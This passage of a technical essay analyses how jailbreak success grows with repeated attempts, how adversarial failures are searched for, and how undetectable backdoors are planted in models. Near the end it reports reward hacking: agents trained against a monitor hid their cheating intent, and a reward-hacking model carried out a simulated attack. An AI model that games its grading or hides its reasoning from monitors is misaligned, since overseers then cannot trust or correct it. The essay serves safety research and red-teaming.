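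The share of single attempts that a defence stops is a poor guide even to this floor. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, using 100 harmful requests and 100 attempts at each. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and another stopped 95.6%, so about 20 attempts got past the first and about 440 got past the second. The 20 successes covered 12 requests and the 440 covered only ten, so the first defence did no better against an attacker with 100 attempts per request. Most of these successes may have been mild, since in an earlier round with the first defence, attackers got a harmful answer to 15 requests but operationally useful details for only one.

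### Averaging over requests

The *attack success rate at N*, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt at request i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, as before. Averaging over K requests gives

ASR@N = 1 − (1/K) Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many requests shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests soon succeed and the remaining failures come mostly from the hard ones. Suppose one request succeeds on half of attempts and another on one in 1,000. The average chance of at least one success is 25% with one attempt, about 50% with ten and only 55% with 100. If both requests had a 25% chance per attempt, it would be 94% with ten.

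Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the differences between requests with a Beta distribution. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have success rates close to zero. The average of (1 − p)ᴺ then has an exact formula, which for large N gives

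ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that are not whole. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded therefore falls as a power of N. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, this share is about 1.69 × N^(−0.4).

The table compares this case with two others that have the same success rate for a single attempt.

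| Attempts per request | All requests equally hard | α = 0.4, β = 4 | α = 0.1, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% | 62% |

With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts always leave about 40% of the remaining requests unsuccessful. A larger α means faster growth. (One passage of the paper has this the wrong way round.)

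A single-attempt rate therefore sets only wide limits on ASR@N. ASR@N is lowest if some requests always succeed and the rest never do, and highest if all requests are equally hard. For example, Gray Swan's single-attempt rate of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons is compatible with anything from 1.4% to 76% after 100 attempts.

If a developer makes every request ten times less likely to succeed on a single attempt, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to succeed on the same share of requests. In the α = 0.4 example, this change lowers the single-attempt rate from 9% to 0.9%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts instead of 100 still succeeds on about 74% of requests.

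### Where the power law comes from

The Beta distribution is convenient, but a power law does not depend on its exact shape. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that only the requests with success rates near zero matter. The argument takes three steps:

1. When p is small, (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e^(−Np). A request is therefore likely to hold out for N attempts only if its p is not much larger than 1/N.
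2. Suppose that near zero, the density of requests with success rate p is Cp^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants.
3. The average share of requests still holding out is then

   ∫₀^∞ Cp^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = CΓ(b)N^(−b),

   which is a power law with exponent b.

They also prove the converse, under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have this form.

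In the example with α = 0.4, about 12% of requests have a success rate below one in 1,000, and 11% have not succeeded after 1,000 attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the large number of hard requests may come partly from how tests are designed and reported. Benchmark designers try to include tasks of varied difficulty, and researchers are more likely to report a neat power law than an untidy curve. The exponent therefore depends on the set of requests as well as the model and the attack.

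### The first measurements

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured this growth on the leading models of the time. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, with a new random variation each time, and people reviewed every answer the automated judge flagged as a possible success. One plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. With random variations, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it rose from 50% after 100 attempts, which cost $9, to 89% after 10,000.

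For many models, the results were close to the power law

−ln(ASR@N) = aN^(−b).

When ASR@N is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so the equation agrees with the formula from the Beta distribution. The two success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, and those for GPT-4o imply about 0.39.

Hughes and colleagues then fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack's final success rate was highest.

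Schaeffer and colleagues used the same data to check their explanation. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent. Most models also had the predicted concentration of requests with very low success rates. Llama 3 8B did not, because at least one attempt at every request succeeded within the budget, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

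The hard requests were largely the same from one model to the next. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rank correlation between models was typically 0.6 to 0.8. Correlations were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a model with an unusual kind of defence.

They also combined the random variations with a known jailbreak that succeeded on only 6.3% of requests by itself. The combination reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 274 attempts, while the random variations alone needed about 6,000.

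### What counts as another attempt

The formula for ASR@N requires attempts that differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own tests did not meet this requirement, because it sent the same prompt 100 times to a model set to choose its most likely answer, which made the attempts nearly identical. They now recommend counting how many different answers a model gives. A low count is a reason to check the test but does not prove a fault, since a filter may be blocking every attempt with the same refusal.

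A model that answers partly at random can respond differently each time it receives the same wording, but repeating a wording is less effective than varying it. Hughes and colleagues found that, across 500 attempts on three leading models, varying the wording succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating it. When they reused a wording that had worked once, it worked again only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, so many successes depended partly on chance as well as on the wording.

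Researchers can measure the early part of the curve without repeating the experiment. If k of M recorded attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that N attempts picked at random from those M include a success is

1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N),

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. With two successes in 100 attempts, for example, the chance of success within ten attempts is 19%. This method cannot estimate success rates for more than M attempts, so anything beyond that has to be extrapolated.

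### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Extrapolating with each request's measured success rate as its p fails for the hard requests. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, its measured rate is zero, so its predicted chance of success is zero no matter how many attempts are made.

Feng and colleagues instead look for the α and β that best explain the number of successes on all the requests together. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a low rate. To predict ASR@N from n attempts per request, they start from the measured ASR@n and use only α to extend the curve:

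ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

In the α = 0.4 example, 26.4% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts. Multiplying this by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.40, gives an estimate of 10.5% after 1,000 attempts, close to the exact figure of 10.6%.

They tested the method on the same 159 requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error was about six points. Using only 40 of the requests raised the average error to 2.9 points.

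Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, although most of these were close. Forecasts would be too low if the exponent rose with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed at α. The true success rate was above 98% in five of the 12 combinations, so we can learn little from these about how a forecast would do on a more resistant model.

Feng and colleagues also found that the number of attempts can change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one after 15.

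### A curve that turns exponential

In the power law, some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider what happens if a strong attack gives every request at least some minimum chance of success. The share of requests still holding out then becomes

1 − ASR@N ≈ CN^(−ν)e^(−μN).

Here ν is the power-law exponent, and the minimum success rate is 1 − e^(−μ), which is close to μ when μ is small. If μ is zero, the formula is an ordinary power law. Otherwise, the exponential term dominates once N is well above 1/μ.

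A small test can miss such a minimum. Suppose each attempt in the α = 0.4 example also had a separate 0.1% chance of succeeding, whatever the request. After 100 attempts the success rate would be 76% instead of 74%, a difference that a test of 159 requests could not reliably detect. After 10,000 attempts, only about two requests in a million would have failed every time, instead of 4%.

Halder and colleagues found power laws with repeated sampling and no attack, and exponential growth under strong attacks. The result also depended on the model. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from a power law, while a much stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports similar trends across models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, several attack methods and several sets of requests.

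### An exponent that drifts

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponential part of these curves may come from the finite size of the test set. Any finite set contains a hardest request. Once the others have almost certainly succeeded, the average depends only on that request, and for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The curve would then become exponential even if harder requests existed outside the test set.

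Biroli ran 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. According to the main judge, at least 90 attempts succeeded for every request, so the hardest request had a success rate of about 1%. The curve therefore turned exponential between 100 and 1,000 attempts. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests, it turned exponential sooner for smaller subsets.

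The two explanations predict different results on larger test sets. If the turn comes from the size of the set, adding requests should delay it. If a strong attack gives every request a minimum success rate, adding requests should stop delaying the turn once the set is large enough. Biroli's subsets support the first explanation for one kind of random variation, but not necessarily for the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues used.

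Mistakes by the judge could also make the curve turn exponential. A judge that wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless answers gives every request a minimum apparent success rate. In Biroli's check of 500 answers from Qwen2.5-3B, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. With the stricter judge, a few requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts, and the curve had not yet turned exponential.

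Biroli also rejects the fixed exponent, proposing instead that the logarithms of the requests' success rates follow a normal distribution. Very low rates would then be much scarcer than in a Beta distribution, and the exponent would keep rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. On Qwen2.5-3B, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, without levelling off. With a Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first, but for α = 0.4 it would level off at 0.4.

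Biroli fitted the drifting exponent to results from five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but ran the 10,000-attempt check on only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using results from 100 variations of each request, the drifting exponent predicted the share of requests for which no attempt had succeeded to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. The drifting exponent also did better than both the Beta method and a fixed power law when the answers were judged in other ways.

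Biroli's forecast from "100 attempts" used 30,000 answers per request, 300 for each variation, to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts with one answer each. Feng and colleagues' forecasts used 100 answers per request. Biroli's result is therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that a small sample can predict success at 10,000 attempts.

### The hardest requests

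The three forms can look alike over the first few hundred attempts but imply very different numbers of hard requests. The table uses the α = 0.4 example for the power law, Biroli's fit to Qwen2.5-7B for the drifting exponent, and a minimum success rate of 0.1% for the exponential form. These examples illustrate the forms and are not three fits to the same data.

| Success rate per attempt | Power law | Drifting exponent | Minimum rate of 0.1% |
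|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 12% of requests | 8% | None |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% | 0.3% | None |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.003% | None |

If the power law holds, an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request may never get it by repetition alone. The extended curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches a 99% success rate only after about a billion attempts per request. If the exponent drifts, far fewer requests are that hard. If every request has at least a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, 10,000 attempts are enough for practically any request. A developer who assumes a power law when one of the other forms is correct will underestimate how often an attacker succeeds with many attempts.

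The opposite mistake is also possible, because none of the three forms allows for requests that can never succeed. If a model lacks the knowledge to answer 5% of the requests, its success rate cannot exceed 95%. Such requests are hard to identify by testing because, by the rule of three, 10,000 failed attempts at a request show only that its success rate is probably below about one in 3,300.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four kinds of attack by how much computation each uses and fits a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Some of these attacks improve their prompts as they go, so the curve describes something different from blind repetition. Its leveling off also does not show that the requests these attacks failed on are safe from other methods.

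The evidence against a fixed power law comes mainly from small models. Biroli adjusted the strength of the variations until a typical request succeeded on 1% to 5% of attempts. Most of the variations required access to the model's weights. A well-defended commercial system might have a much lower success rate and a different mix of hard requests.

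## When a failure that exists can be found quickly

A directed search can take far fewer tries than blind repetition, but only if the system's responses show which changes bring it closer to failure. The lock with 20 switches is never more than 20 flips from opening, but without the lights, a person can only guess which switches to flip.

Likewise, the geometric theorems prove that a failure is nearby but don't provide a way to find it. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that theorists have mostly asked whether adversarial examples exist, while the attackers that matter in practice are algorithms with limited time. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An efficient search provably finds the nearby failures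 in some systems, but in others it provably can't if standard assumptions in cryptography are correct.

### Searching one part at a time

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) considered inputs made of n independent parts, with distance measured by the number of parts changed. They proved that if the failure rate is a constant such as 1%, a polynomial-time search can turn almost any input into a failure by changing about √n parts. Their method does not work for failure rates below about 1/√n, a limit that Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody removed in *Computational Concentration of Measure*. Concentration of measure proves only that a nearby failure exists, and results that also give an efficient algorithm for finding it are called computational concentration of measure.

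The search works through the input from the first part to the last. At each stage it estimates the chance of failure if the parts it has already settled stay as they are and the rest are random. It does this by running the system on many random completions. Let μ be the failure rate and let λ = √(2 ln(1/μ)/n). For each part, the search does the following:

1. Find the value of the part that gives the highest chance of failure.
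2. If that value would multiply the chance by at least e^λ, use it.
3. If the part's existing value would divide the chance by at least e^λ, replace it with the best value.
4. Otherwise, leave the part alone.

The chance of failure starts at μ. Once every part has a value, the chance must be 0 or 1. The search never accepts a value that would reduce the chance to 0, so it ends at 1, which is a failure. The 2018 method made a change only when it would alter the chance by a fixed amount. When μ is small, the chance could fall to 0 without triggering a change.

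The logarithm of the chance has to rise by ln(1/μ) in total. Each change gains at least λ, while random variation in the parts costs at most λ²/2 per part on average. Therefore

λ × (average number of changes) − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ),

and with the chosen λ, the average number of changes is at most √(2n ln(1/μ)). This is exactly twice the limit that concentration of measure gives for the average distance to the nearest failure.

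This calculation assumes the chances are known exactly. By the theorem, a search that estimates them by sampling succeeds on a fraction 1 − δ of random inputs, uses a number of changes proportional to √(n ln(1/(μδ))), and runs in time polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ.

Suppose 10,000 people toss a coin in turn, and some rule converts the list of results into a yes or a no, with only 1% of lists giving a yes. Whatever the rule is, someone who can override tosses as they happen, without seeing the later ones, can get a yes almost every time by overriding at most about 303 tosses on average. If only one list in a million gives a yes, the figure is 526. Simple rules can take fewer. For example, if the rule requires at least 5,117 heads, which also happens about 1% of the time, a typical list is 117 heads short, so overriding 117 tails is enough.

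The search has to use the results of earlier queries to choose later ones. Reversing 300 tosses chosen at random typically changes the number of heads by only about 17. Etesami and colleagues prove that a search can need exponentially many queries if it fixes them all in advance or only tries inputs close to the original. Their own method avoids the second problem because its random completions are mostly far from the original, even though the failure it ends with is close.

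### The price of estimating a small chance

The search needs at least about 1/μ runs of the system to estimate a failure probability of μ, so it is no faster than random testing at finding a failure. Its advantage is that the failure it finds is close to a chosen input.

On the lock without lights, the method would make only ten flips on average. But to learn whether the first switch is right, it would have to try random settings of the other 19 until one opened the lock. If the first switch is right, that takes about half a million tries, the last of which opens the lock.

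The theorem is therefore useful only if the failure rate is *non-negligible*, meaning at least one over some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The lock's failure rate of 1/2ⁿ is too small. The theorem also can't explain how a search of at most 1,000 steps found errors in the spheres network when a random sample of 20 million points contained none.

Even a polynomial running time can be impractical. The method also works on training sets, with each example as one part, but for the set of 50,000 examples described earlier, estimating the chances would mean training the model millions of times.

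The assumption of independent parts also excludes photographs, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The parts are not independent on a sphere either, and the guarantee there is weaker. Etesami and colleagues can efficiently find a failure within a distance of about n^(−1/4), although the nearest one is within about n^(−1/2). When n is 10,000, these distances are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

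### Why gradients help

Someone who has a neural network's weights doesn't need to estimate chances by sampling. A classifier with two labels typically computes a score and chooses the label by whether it is positive. The *gradient* of the score lists how fast the score changes with each input value. Computing the whole gradient takes about as much work as a few runs of the network, however many input values there are.

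Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that for networks with random weights, one step along the gradient is usually enough to change the label. They considered an input vector with d values and a length of √d. With high probability, three things are then true:

- The score is no more than about 1 in size.
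- The gradient has a length of about 1.
- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.

The network therefore behaves almost like a linear function near the input, and a step of length about 1 in the right direction changes the sign of the score. If d is 10,000, the input has a length of 100, so the step is about 1% of that length.

A random change would have to be far larger to move the score as much, as in the noise tests by Ford and colleagues. Its length would have to be about 100, the same as the input's.

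Bubeck and colleagues note that for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, a single direction calculated from the weights alone works for almost any input. An attacker could calculate it once and reuse it. The theorem requires that the number of hidden units not be exponentially large compared with d and, for ReLU networks, that it be somewhat larger than d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other kinds of units and, according to Daniely, needs no condition on the number of units.

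These theorems support the explanation Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, that networks are easy to fool because they are too close to linear. But some adversarially trained networks resist an attack that takes a single gradient step and are still fooled by one that takes many smaller steps. Bubeck and colleagues say that explaining this theoretically is a challenge. Proving that errors exist also remains easier than showing how to find them, since Daniely's theorem about convolutional networks doesn't come with a search algorithm.

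### Finding the nearest failure

Certifying a network can be much harder than attacking it, because certification requires showing that no failure is closer than a given distance, while an attacker usually needs only a close failure. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

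The proof works because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. It is therefore possible to build a network that changes its label only on inputs that make a particular formula true. Finding an adversarial example for that network means solving the formula, and no known method solves every such formula quickly. Estimating the distance to the nearest adversarial example can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, for one common measure of distance, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n for every network with n units, unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution. For a million units, that factor is about 14.

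Making a network robust is probably even harder than attacking it. An attacker has to find one bad input, but a developer has to find weights for which no bad input exists. Marro and Lombardi prove that the developer's problem belongs to a class that most complexity theorists believe is strictly harder than NP.

However, these results are about the worst case, and the networks people train may be much easier to search. Marro and Lombardi tested this on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they could calculate the exact distance to the nearest error. A pool of seven standard attacks overestimated this distance by only 2% to 5% on average. Nobody can make the same comparison on a large network, because the exact calculation takes too long.

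An unsuccessful search is therefore ambiguous. When Gilmer and colleagues found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, the networks may have had none, or the search may have missed them.

### Failures hidden behind a key

Cryptographers create problems that are easy for someone with a secret key and infeasible for everyone else. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) use such problems to defend a classifier. In their example, every genuine input carries a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The classifier rejects inputs whose signatures don't match. Misclassified inputs still exist close to ordinary ones, but finding one requires forging a signature.

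Photographs don't come with signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether the same idea could help image classifiers. They also prove, conversely, that if failures exist that efficient attackers can't find, and the inputs can be sampled efficiently, then some problems in NP must be hard on average. Any such protection therefore has to rely on computational hardness.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that a dishonest developer can use the same hardness against a customer. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the company has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden weakness that it can exploit with a secret key. The key lets the company slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

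Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor of this kind can be added to any classifier. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This is true even if the tester can read the weights, although they might notice an unusual mechanism in the model. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones.

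The paper also proves that, for certain networks with one hidden layer, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from one trained honestly, even with access to all the weights and training data. The company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. This backdoor is easier to copy, since one altered input and its original are enough to reveal the key.

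The company needs only one try to find the failure. If forging a signature takes 2¹²⁸ tries, a tester making a billion billion tries per second would need about ten trillion years.

This makes robustness harder to certify. If someone invented a training method that always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest developer could deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input is close to one it misclassifies. The customer would have to check how the developer trained the model, including where the random numbers came from, or use a defence that works without detecting the backdoor.

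### Undetectable and unfindable

Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, people other than its owner may be able to exploit it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in one of the 2022 constructions for one-layer networks, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

Their own construction prevents this for a different kind of failure. It makes a network give almost the same output for two different inputs, as when a recognition system can't tell two images apart. The developer can use the key to find a second input like this for any given input, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is infeasible without the key to find any pair whose outputs are nearly as close.

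Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell these models from honestly trained ones. The tester could find the pairs by exhaustive search, but honestly trained networks of the same type contain similar pairs, so finding one doesn't show that someone planted it. Networks of this type therefore have failures that nobody can feasibly find, even when nobody planted them.

The theorem requires a first layer that compresses the input and whose random weights stay fixed during training. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, which most networks aren't guaranteed to do. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends work on undetectable backdoors to modern image classifiers, including transformers.

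An attacker who can only tamper with training data is much more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger solely through the labels of training examples. The trigger works only if the training process learns the rule that separates triggering inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a trigger whose rule is too hard for that defender to learn.

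Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together, but when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and these may be very hard to get. The result also doesn't cover attackers who can write the weights directly or control the random numbers.

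### What makes a search cheap

A backdoored model's failure rate and the distance to its nearest failure don't depend on who is searching, but someone who has the backdoor's key can find a failure faster. If a tester searches and finds nothing, that is therefore evidence only about attackers who know no more than the tester does. Testers can also be the ones with better information. Uesato and colleagues, for example, used training records to find an agent's failures thousands of times faster than random testing.

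Feedback from the model is the most important help for an attacker without a key. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats attackers who can only run a model and attackers who have its weights as two ends of a scale, and examines how many queries the first kind needs to match the second. An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, this takes 150,529 runs, while an attacker with the weights needs one gradient calculation.

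Feedback is useful only if it changes smoothly enough to guide the search. The lights on the lock show progress with every correct switch, but a signature check rejects a signature with one wrong digit just as it rejects a random one.

Similar models can help guide the search, because attacks that work on one often work on another. In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) used other image classifiers to find promising directions for changing an image. This cut the average number of queries by up to half and the median by up to three-quarters, compared with the best earlier methods. It worked even when the other classifiers had been trained on a small, separate set of images.

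A searcher with none of these aids has to guess, which is practical only when the failure rate is not negligible. Language models are often between these extremes. Rewording a prompt might raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. That is a lot of progress, but someone who sees only the answers would need roughly 10,000 of them to notice it.

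## When the model itself does the searching

A system can find its own failures without an attacker, as a side effect of doing its job. Training adjusts a model until its answers score well, some products generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, and an agent tries one approach after another to reach a goal. Each of these processes favours whatever scores well or completes the task, and sometimes a failure does that best. How common failures can become depends on the kind of search.

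### Choosing the best of many answers

Suppose that a model gives an unwanted answer with probability p. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n independent answers, a program called a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The user can get an unwanted answer only if at least one of the n answers is unwanted. By the formula for repeated attempts, the probability of this is

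1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

If p is one in a million and n is 10,000, the limit is about 1%. The system reaches this limit only if the reward model scores every unwanted answer above all the others. A good reward model scores unwanted answers below the others, so selection makes them rarer.

### Training the same distance from the base model

Developers can also train the model itself to give high-scoring answers. They usually limit how far training moves it from the *base model* it started as, and they measure this distance by *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). If π₀(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the trained model's, the KL divergence is

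Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The logarithm measures how much more likely training has made an answer, and the sum averages this over the trained model's answers. The result is zero if training changes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Best-of-n sampling also moves a system away from its base model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 8.21 nats for n = 10,000. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. It is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, but it can be far too high for a model with few possible answers. With only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats.

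Now suppose that training moves a model by the same 8.21 nats. Raising the probability of an unwanted answer from p to a requires a KL divergence of at least

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

Multiplying the probabilities of all unwanted answers by one factor and those of all other answers by another achieves this minimum. If p is one in a million, the expression equals 8.21 when a is about 64%.

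| Base rate of the unwanted answer | Limit for the best of 10,000 | Limit for training with the same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 64% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 43% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000001% | 32% |

Choosing the best of 10,000 samples makes any given answer at most 10,000 times as likely. Training with the same KL divergence can make a few answers 640,000 times as likely if it changes the rest very little, because KL divergence only limits an average of logarithms. To guarantee that training didn't raise a one-in-a-million failure above 1%, a developer would have to keep the KL divergence below 0.082 nats, a hundredth of the figure for best-of-10,000 sampling.

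These limits describe the worst case. Training approaches them only if the reward favours the unwanted answers, and training usually has to sample an answer before rewarding it. A one-in-a-trillion failure might never come up in training, although rewarding similar behaviour could still make it more likely.

### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what its developers want. Training a model against it usually improves the model's answers at first, but past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called *reward over-optimisation*.

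*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues that used a "real" reward and a simpler stand-in. The two closely matched on the base model's answers, so the stand-in would have looked accurate in any test on ordinary answers. But as training raised the stand-in reward and moved the model away from its base, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola.

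Whether a KL limit prevents this depends on how rare the largest scoring errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the limit can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in a trillion by a million points. Training that raised the frequency of such answers to one in 100,000 would raise the average score by ten points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Nearly all the other answers would be no better than before. If the probability of an error above t points were e⁻ᵗ instead, gaining ten points from scoring errors would require a KL divergence of roughly 10 nats.

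Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with the safer, light-tailed case. A directed search found one text with an unusually high score, but making the model give that text in 1% of its answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.03. The proof that a KL penalty works in the light-tailed case also assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of the answer's true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

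A KL limit also relies on the safety of the base model, which usually imitates human writing. If people would never take some action but the base model gives it a probability of one in a million, a limit of 8.21 nats still allows the trained model to take it 64% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that more human data need not solve this, even for an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the data by Bayes' rule. Each explanation of how people behave has a counterpart that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising reward. The data so far cannot distinguish the two. If the switch takes k extra bits to describe, the counterpart keeps at least 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the original, so a model could start maximising reward after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about k bits. A language model that Cohen and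 colleagues trained under a KL limit exploited simple behaviours its base model had not ruled out, a result they call bad but not catastrophic.

Later work has tried to correct the reward model instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains it not to overrate unfamiliar answers. This made the KL limit unnecessary, whereas removing the limit with an ordinary reward model led to a large KL divergence and poor answers.

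In *reward hacking*, a model gets a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Training against it can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which developers rewarded agents for reasoning that a monitor did not flag. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

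Reward hacking can also carry over to more serious behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which includes a simulated attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Eight standard Claude models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs.

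### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a search method with a built-in limit on harm. It takes possible actions from a base distribution that the designers trust, such as what a person might do, ranks them by estimated usefulness, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the best-scoring action.

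The guarantee has a short proof, which Carey (2019) sets out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*:

1. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution. A quantilizer takes an action in the top fraction with probability D(a)/q and any other action with probability 0. (An action on the borderline falls somewhere between.) Its probability Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q.
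2. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. The expected harm is then

   Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a),

   or at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

The designers do not need to know which actions are harmful, as long as the base distribution rarely includes them.

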